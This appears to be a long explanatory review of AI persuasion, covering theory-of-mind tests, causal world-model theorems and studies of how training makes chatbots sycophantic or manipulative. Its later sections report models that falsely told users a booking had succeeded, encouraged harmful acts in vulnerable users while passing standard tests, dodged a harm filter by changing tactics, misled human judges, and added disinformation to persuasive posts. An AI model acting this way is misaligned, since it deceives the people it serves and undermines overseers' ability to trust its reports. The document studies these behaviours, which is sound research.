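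Moore and colleagues argue that knowing when to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, because it requires noticing that your picture of the other person is incomplete. Another reasonable reading is that o1-preview had most of the ability but lacked the habit of asking. The difference matters in practice because whoever writes the prompt can supply that habit by telling the model to ask.

The bot may also have been an unfair test for a language model, because it never volunteered relevant information and these models learn mostly from text by people who do. In a check of 74 messages, the program that sorted them missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact, and such misses could have kept any persuader from winning. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that weak multi-step planning or poor tracking of information could explain the results without any difference in how o3 represents minds.

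Answering the main question doesn't require settling what o3 can do. The comparison with the bot shows that neither o3 nor the human persuaders usually won by finding facts that fitted the listener's beliefs and values. A system with an excellent model of people could persuade them without using it, as the human players did. This may depend on the listener. Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than models like o3 at persuading listeners who think hard about each argument, because tailored arguments should matter more with such listeners, but they did not test this.

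### Newer models

No model newer than o3 seems to have a published MindGames result, but models have improved considerably on other tests since then. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 and a recent Claude model get nearly everything right on classic story-based tests of theory of mind. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because o3 performed much worse when it had to find the information itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that act on their own, describes a common criticism that such tests measure whether a model can predict what others think or do, but neglect whether it adapts its own behaviour accordingly.

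Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of newer models in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters, including beliefs about what another character believed. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but could not argue with the characters. For example, a model could give a character a false belief about where an object was by letting the character see it, sending the character out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. On tasks that involved false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded a little less than half the time, and two older, smaller Claude models almost never did.

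GPT-5 can therefore plan a sequence of actions around what others will come to believe, which is a large part of planning theory of mind. The characters always did as they were told and had no hidden preferences, so the test doesn't cover the step where o3 failed. Slater and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 may have relied on shortcuts. Its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did. In 74 of the 440 false-belief tasks, it also completed the task but failed the matching questions about who believed what, which would be odd if it used one general understanding of minds for both.

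Newer models can also infer some hidden beliefs from behaviour. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games in which the best move depends on how many steps ahead an opponent thinks. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, were mostly accurate. In one version they saw only samples of their opponents' play, and they did better when their written reasoning considered what the opponents believed.

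o1-preview improved a great deal after seeing one example, and the leading models of late 2026 are more capable still, so they may well be able to win in HIDDEN now. Winning would show that they can model a listener when a task demands it, but not that they do so in ordinary conversations, where o3 and the human persuaders managed without it.

### Understanding the argument

A system may also persuade people without understanding the debate it is taking part in. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) conclude that language models debate persuasively but cannot show that they understand the structure of the arguments.

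Of the 51 debates, 38 were between a person and a model and 13 were between two models. The human debaters chose topics they felt strongly about, from cats and dogs to the legalisation of cannabis. About 7% of them said afterwards that they had changed their position. The effect on audiences looked larger. Fifteen people listened to audio versions of the debates in three groups of five. The group that didn't know AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the two groups that knew. The groups were very small, and the changes of mind were self-reported.

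To measure comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan asked five professional annotators to identify and score the arguments in each debate. The annotators judged, among other things, whether a speaker gave reasons for a claim, whether the reasons were relevant, whether the speaker had answered any counterarguments, and who won. Four language models then did the same. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the arguments. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 across models and questions, and the best average was 0.3. The models often reported that a speaker had given no reasons where the annotators had found some. The models were also less consistent, naming the side they had given the most points as the winner only 55% of the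 time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

This is weaker evidence of persuasion without understanding than it first appears, because the models that judged the debates had not taken part in them. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did most of the debating, while GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 did the judging. De Wynter and Yuan used different models as judges so that models would not favour their own arguments, but this meant that no single model both persuaded people and failed the comprehension test. Disagreeing with annotators is also not quite the same as failing to understand, since agreement among the annotators about who had won was only 0.41.

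Even if the result holds, it concerns a different ability from the one MindGames tests. The judging models had to understand how a claim and its reasons fit together, which someone can do without considering the listener. In MindGames, o3 had full information about the proposals but struggled to account for what the bot knew and wanted. De Wynter and Yuan also required their main debating model to write down its opponent's position and strategy before each reply, so their debates are poor evidence about persuasion without a model of the listener.

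Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, come closer to testing persuasion and argument in the same system. They ran 192 debates about British politics between 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. When members of the public compared excerpts for persuasiveness, the nine AI versions took the top nine places. Under formal debating rules, where a speaker loses by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim, a student ranked first and students took about half of the top ten places. Giving the models a library of arguments tended to make them sound more persuasive without reliably helping them win.

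The formal ranking has a serious weakness, which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. Each model's own judgment determined whether it had conceded. A model trained to be agreeable might give up a strong position, and a model that rarely concedes might keep defending a hopeless one. Some of the gap between sounding persuasive and winning may therefore reflect how readily the models concede more than how well they argue.

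## How much causal understanding must a good persuader have?

The small British chatbot and o3 both changed people's minds with little sign of modelling the listener. The experiments don't show why this is possible or when it should stop working. The mathematics of cause and effect helps answer both questions because it distinguishes knowing what effect an action has from knowing why it has that effect.

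### Effects without mechanisms

Suppose a canvasser keeps a log of conversations, and in it people tend to change their opinions more after hearing statistics than after hearing stories. The statistics may not have caused the larger changes. The canvasser might save statistics for people who look friendly, and friendly people may be easier to persuade whatever they hear.

A chatbot that sees only the text of the conversation cannot make this mistake. Whatever leads it to choose one reply over another is either in the text, which the log records, or a matter of chance. Among conversations with the same text so far, the listeners who got a statistic therefore differ only by chance from those who got a story, as in a randomised trial. In symbols:

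P(change | history, do(reply)) = P(change | history, reply)

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". *Change* is how far the listener's opinion has moved by the end of the conversation, *history* is everything said so far, and *reply* is the chatbot's next message. The term do(reply) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that somebody sets the reply from outside, regardless of what the chatbot would otherwise have sent. The left side is therefore the causal effect of sending the reply, and the right side is a frequency that anyone can estimate from the log.

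The equation assumes that nothing missing from the recorded history influences both the choice of reply and the change of opinion. This assumption would fail if the developer told the chatbot which party each listener supported but left that out of the log. The chatbot must also have some chance of sending each reply after each history, since the log holds no information about replies the chatbot never sends. The effect of a reply includes the effects of whatever the chatbot usually says afterwards.

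No two long conversations are identical, so a real system has to generalise from similar ones and will make errors. One example is the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict opinion change.

### When the audience changes

An invented example shows what a system lacks if it knows only the effects of its replies. A council uses a chatbot to win support for a new tram line. In the first town, 80% of the doubters worry about cost and 20% about noise, and in the second town the proportions are reversed. Figures on cost move a person who worries about cost by 10 points and have no effect on anyone else. Figures on noise work the same way for people who worry about noise. The chatbot must choose its reply before the listener mentions either worry.

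| Reply | Average change in the first town | Average change in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on cost | 8 points | 2 points |
| Figures on noise | 2 points | 8 points |

A system that learned from the first town sends figures on cost. If it keeps sending them in the second town, it gains 2 points when it could have gained 8. Its estimates for the first town were correct, but they combined how common each worry is with how each reply affects a person who has that worry.

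A causal model separates how common each worry is from how a reply affects the people who have it. The average effect of a reply is the share of people with each worry multiplied by the reply's effect on them, added up over the worries. Only the shares differ between the towns. A local survey would supply the new shares, so the system could calculate before sending any messages that figures on noise should gain 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a general method from the same idea. It represents a change in conditions as an intervention on a causal model, so that a planner can evaluate a strategy under the change in advance. Causal models can also relearn faster. According to *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020), their advantage is large when the change affects a cause but not its link to the effect,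 as it does here.

The system without a causal model can recover by testing both replies again. If listeners' opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing each reply on about 175 listeners would give the system a four-in-five chance of detecting the 6-point difference. A popular chatbot could easily reach that many people, although a real system would have far more than two replies to test.

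The system may not even need to retest if listeners say what worries them. Enough people in the first town were worried about noise for the system to learn how to answer them. Once someone in the second town mentions noise, the system can use its old estimates for people with that worry. A change in how people respond is harder to deal with. If a scandal has made people in the second town distrust all official figures, both replies may fail, and the system could not have predicted this from the first town's data.

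### What an agent must know to cope with new conditions

A causal model is useful in the tram example, though another method might have worked as well. But Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that can cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model, however its developers built or trained it.

Richens and Everitt model the world as a network of variables that cause one another. The agent makes one decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its *regret* is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. They assume that the best decision depends on what the world is like, and that the decision does not alter the variables behind the score, just as a forecast does not alter the weather. They also assume that the agent does well after a very wide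 range of changes, which include fixing any variable at a value, shifting it, or choosing at random among such interventions. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions.

If the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, for almost all tasks they determine the whole causal network of variables that affect the score, meaning which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable happens to make no difference to the expected score. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate network. The errors in this network grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

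The proof recovers the network from the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might bet on whether a patient will recover, winning the same amount for either correct bet. An experimenter tells the agent that the patient will get a drug with probability q, and otherwise something that certainly prevents recovery. If the drug works with probability p, the overall chance of recovery is q × p, so a perfect agent bets on recovery only when q × p is above one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

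In another series of bets, the patient goes untreated with probability q and otherwise gets a cure that always works. The point at which the agent switches its bet might imply that 30% of untreated patients recover. Together, the agent's bets show that the drug raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 80%, although nobody asked it about the drug. The full proof repeats this procedure for each variable, working backwards from the score to its causes and then to their causes.

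The theorem does not apply directly to a persuader, because a message changes the listener and so alters the variables that determine the score. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such decisions, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a follow-up paper that, judging by its title, makes this extension. A single message would fit the original setting if the listener's existing traits were treated as the world and the change of opinion as the score, but the proof assumes that the scoring rule is known. Here that rule would describe how each message affects each kind of person, so the proof would assume the knowledge it is supposed to show a persuader must have.

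The theorem also assumes far more robustness than anyone has shown in a shallow persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their chatbot on only one population, and the theorem does not cover a system that adapts to a new audience by collecting new feedback. It therefore gives no reason to think that their chatbot had a causal model of its listeners, though it does suggest that a persuader would need one to succeed immediately with any unfamiliar audience.

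### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

New goals raise a different problem from new conditions. In *General agents contain world models* (first titled *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one environment. They define a world model as a set of probabilities P, each giving the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.

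They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals consisting of up to n steps in order. It must achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

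|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for one that can handle 101 steps. Success at longer goals requires a more accurate world model.

This proof also relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice switches. The agent must repeat an action many times and can aim to get a certain outcome either at most k times or more than k times. Its first move shows which goal it has chosen. If the outcome has a 30% chance and there are 100 attempts, a perfect agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, which reveals the probability. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, a simpler version of the procedure recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

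When n is 1, the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about this case, in which every goal concerns only the state immediately after the next action. An optimal agent of this kind needs to know which action is most likely to bring about each desired result, but its choices put no limit on what any single probability could be. For example, if all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so the agent would behave the same way whether an outcome had a 1% chance or a 99% chance.

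The argument relies on ties between actions, meaning actions that work equally well. When actions differ, the agent's choices still give some information about which works better, but not how much better. A persuader that works one message at a time needs about that much knowledge, enough to rank the available replies.

The British chatbot was slightly less short-sighted, because its scorer predicted how much opinion would change by the end of the conversation. But its only goal was to raise agreement, and the first theorem requires competence at a range of goals. So neither theorem shows whether the chatbot had a world model. It may have learned a good deal about people from its training text, whether or not the task required it.

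Even an agent covered by the first theorem may know only the effects of its own actions. If two features of the world always change together, an agent that knows how its actions change both can plan just as well without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. A persuader planning a long campaign in one town has to know what its messages do there. To move to another town without fresh data, it also has to know something about why they work.

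Human listeners don't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before they heard an argument, and a persuader never sees the whole of a listener's mind. The second problem may be easier to solve, because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

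### Do models learn mechanisms anyway?

A model may learn more than its task requires, so researchers need experiments to find out what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

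The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

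Vafa and colleagues' general method, the inductive-bias probe, is to retrain a model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then examine how it generalises. In the board game Othello, the state is the position on the board, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that relies on the position should treat such sequences alike and distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating equivalent sequences alike and 0.62 for distinguishing non-equivalent ones, while an untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84.

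The trained models nevertheless chose legal moves about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues retrained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. A reward model could similarly learn just enough about listeners to rank replies.

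Richens and Everitt describe another Othello experiment with a more favourable result, in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a trained model and altered it. The model's predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. A model can therefore contain a usable representation of the world and still not rely on it when it learns something new. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes similarly mixed results for language models, which can represent geographical coordinates and simple physical concepts but often fail at causal reasoning over several steps.

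In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the planet model had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the model more stable. Their transformer then learned a coherent model of the orbits, but it was Kepler's rather than Newton's. It fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continued the curve. It represented the forces precisely only when the researchers restricted it to the last two positions.

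The ellipse-fitting version predicted more accurately because it used many past positions, which made it less sensitive to noise. So training for accuracy in familiar conditions can favour a model that does not represent the mechanism, even when the same kind of network could learn it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based version would do better in conditions unlike its training data, which would fit the theorem about robust agents.

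These were small networks that learned from a single kind of data. Large language models are also trained on textbooks, arguments and many explanations of why people changed their minds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that a model trained to predict such diverse text may learn a mixture of predictive models, including models of actions and interactions.

### New discoveries

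The leading models of late 2026 go well beyond repeating what worked in familiar cases. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, a large class of rules for transforming an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one that contains only zero. Claude constructed a rule that does not. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all three (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

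Earlier in 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in more than two dimensions (SciTechDaily, *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*). An OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May (The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). In the same article, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg is sceptical, pointing out that machines are good at checking large numbers of polynomials for a counterexample. His objection is weaker against the invariant subspace result, which required a proof that none of infinitely many subspaces qualified.

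The strongest models' success in mathematics shows that they can work out how an unfamiliar structure behaves, so a persuader built on one of them doesn't lack understanding in general. That success doesn't measure how well the model understands listeners. But in a familiar setting with plenty of feedback, a system can persuade people by knowing which replies work without knowing why, though a strong model may know why as well.

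### Resistant people and long campaigns

Even if this is true, the most worrying kind of persuasion arguably requires deep understanding. According to the theorems, the most knowledge is needed under the conditions faced by someone who wants to change the minds of many different people, against their resistance and over many months. Conditions change from one person to the next, and a long campaign is a goal with many steps. People who resist also learn to recognise a technique, so using it makes the old data less reliable. The rational bot that defeated o3 in the experiments by Moore and colleagues was an extreme case of a resistant listener, since only the right facts could persuade it.

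Feedback also becomes scarce. A campaign of ten messages with two options for each has 1,024 possible sequences. Testing each sequence on 175 people would take about 179,000 people, and each result would take months. A learning system would need far fewer people because it can apply what it learns from one sequence to similar ones, but it could not try every sequence and keep what works, as it can with single replies. It would have to predict the results of sequences it had never tried, and a model of the listener is the obvious way to do that.

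This argument is strong for a persuader that must succeed with particular people, such as one trying to talk a suspicious official into handing over a password over months of correspondence. It is weaker for mass persuasion. A political campaign can win by moving the average voter slightly, ignore everyone who resists, and keep testing messages as opinion changes.

A persuader that needs a world model may still not use it in a recognisable way. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's responses to different goals must contain the world model's information, but they say this does not show that the agent uses it to plan. A system could therefore learn a great deal about its listeners and run a long, successful campaign without ever forming a plan that an observer could find.

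## How can manipulation arise when nothing plans it?

Training can make a chatbot manipulative even if neither the developer nor the chatbot plans to manipulate anyone. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies and picks one partly at random, so its replies to the same message can differ. Suppose people show a chatbot seriously flawed business plans, and some of its replies point out the flaws while others praise the plans. If praise gets slightly more thumbs-up and the developer trains the chatbot on those ratings, praise becomes more common. The next round of training starts with this more flattering chatbot and pushes it further in the same direction.

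False confidence can spread in the same way. People who can't check an answer often prefer one that sounds certain, so a confident mistake may earn a better rating than an admission of doubt. None of this requires the chatbot to represent flattery or bluffing as a way to win approval. Similarly, harmless hoverflies evolved the stripes of a wasp without planning to deceive birds, because birds ate fewer of the striped ones.

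Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training has this effect. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training moves the language model towards replies that score highly without letting it stray too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

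new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", e is about 2.718, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. If the reward is one point higher for agreement than for correction, the share of replies that agree rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 3.

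The formula also shows what can prevent the problem. If the original model never agrees with false beliefs, training has nothing to strengthen. If correction always scores higher than agreement, training makes agreement rarer. But a higher average score for correction is not always enough, because strong training and best-of-n selection both favour the highest-scoring replies, and a few flattering replies may score highest. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

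### Training on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how far this can go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each of four settings, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on these ratings and collected new ones.

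| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | Claim the booking had worked, or raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A good experience after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
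| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Since it may be unrealistic for every user to reward such replies, the researchers also varied the share of therapy users who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Background details in the conversations suggested which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result did not require these particular details. The two groups rewarded different replies, so the model could get the most reward by basing its replies on such details.

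This targeting made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant then switched from falsely claiming success to talking users out of the booking. A remark about bad weather at the destination looks like advice, so it is harder to detect than a false claim of success, which users discover when no ticket arrives. Nothing had to plan this change, because the filter removed one rewarded behaviour and training strengthened another that the filter missed.

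The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can produce, but not how often real feedback is that bad. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the risky-choices setting is unrealistic. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the reactions of people using Meta's chatbot. Users could add a heart to a reply, and did so for about one in a thousand. A reward model learned to predict the hearts, and the researchers combined its scores with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more hearts than a version that ignored them. It also became noticeably more "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

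When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation warmly, so affectionate farewells tended to come with hearts. The model had apparently learned to produce the farewells whether or not the conversation had been good. This is a harmless example of causally shallow persuasion. Real feedback does contain some useful information, though, since users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot the following week.

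### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind involved ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

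OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

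Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and compared it with the old version in a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The users in the trial liked the new model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The trial was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped to cause it. If users give flattery higher ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

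These accounts are OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. They are still the clearest public evidence that ordinary product decisions can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic without anyone intending it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release.

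### Wrong answers that convince people

Companies also train models on the judgements of people they pay to rate replies. These raters have less reason than users to enjoy flattery, but they can still make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would learn to exploit those mistakes. The researchers used a reward model based on human judgements to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each program, since people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests.

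The researchers then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the models were trained, although it was hardly any more accurate. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

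Later work has considerably weakened these results, which many researchers cited as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer, so it could improve its score only by sounding right. The code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

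Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the experiments with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or another of their changes probably mattered too. They did not repeat the tests with human judges. Wen and colleagues reply in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that busy people don't check long documents either, so a reward model without the passage is realistic.

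A developer who trains a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much standard training misleads people. But raters can't easily check every answer, such as a forecast or advice about whether to leave a job, and in these cases feedback may only be able to reward a reply for being convincing. Carroll, who also co-led the study with simulated users, accepts that training on user feedback has caused problems of this kind in real products.

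### How much flattery comes from rewards?

Recent evidence suggests that much of a model's sycophancy is present before it is trained on preferences, although feedback is often blamed for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. After learning from example conversations, but before training on people's preferences between replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

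A model can therefore learn to flatter by imitation, which requires no more planning than learning from rewards. The study does not show that feedback is harmless, because its models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse replies. In the earlier study, simulated users rated a model repeatedly as it changed, and repeated training gives a small bias more chances to grow.

The bias depends on who gives the feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements. In each one, people preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. When the user made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in ratings by visitors to a public website that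 compares chatbots, but slightly negative in a collection designed to represent diverse values in five countries.

Developers can also introduce sycophancy while trying to teach a model good traits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 points, and by 11 points when users stated their own belief.

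### Competing for an audience

A company selling something has a stronger reason to reward persuasion than one that wants a pleasant chatbot. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. The model then trained on the winners. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of the two messages.

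The trained models won more often, but they produced more harmful content in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of one model's posts that contained disinformation. In the one exception, the other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The share of sales pitches with misleading claims stayed below 3% for both models.

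These numbers are small, but a company that sends millions of messages would send many thousands of false ones. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. A made-up detail like that can win because the audience sees only the pitches and can't check them. Real people also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so at least some of the improvement extended beyond the simulated audience.

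Training can also affect when a model persuades. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arguments for 56 uncontroversial claims, after removing every argument meant to deceive. They then gave it conversations in which a simulated user doubted some claim, but they didn't ask it to persuade anyone. The model argued for conspiracy theories in 23% of these conversations before this training and 59% after. For plainly harmful claims, such as one recommending kidnapping, the rate rose from 0% to 4%.

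The original model usually mentioned several points of view, whereas the trained one tended to argue for one side. Training on examples that were harmless in themselves seems to have given it a general habit of arguing. Training on openly malicious replies had a much larger effect, raising the rate of persuasion attempts for plainly harmful claims to 82%. Adjusting the model's internal activity did not reliably make it try to persuade people unasked, even in a direction derived from examples of persuasion. The researchers measured only attempts, in one small model, so the results don't show whether its arguments would have changed anyone's mind.

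### Is this manipulation?

People disagree about whether unplanned influence counts as manipulation, mainly because they disagree about intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four elements that definitions combine in different ways. The booking assistant that hid its errors illustrates these elements.

| Element | Meaning | The booking assistant |
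|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Hiding the error earned better ratings |
| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how the behaviour serves an objective | Unclear |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to influence them | The user could not see that the booking had failed |
| Harm | The person is worse off | The user has no ticket |

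Some definitions of manipulation, such as the one by Akbulut and colleagues, require intent. The best argument for this is that the other three elements can occur together by accident. During training, a model might produce a single misleading message that happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. A definition that counts this as manipulation seems too broad if the model never does it again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly argues for intent as a way to distinguish chance from a systematic pattern. Intent also helps predict what a system will do next, because a system pursuing a goal will look for another route when someone blocks the first.

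Other definitions, such as El-Sayed and colleagues', depend on a message's likely effect. The best argument for this approach is that the person is deceived whether or not the system intended it, and nobody has a reliable test for intent in a neural network. Carroll and colleagues point out that the proposed tests usually require knowing the system's goals and how it represents the world, which are hard to determine for a language model. A rule that required proof of intent would therefore be hardest to apply to the systems that people understand least. The same disagreement exists in financial law, where market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

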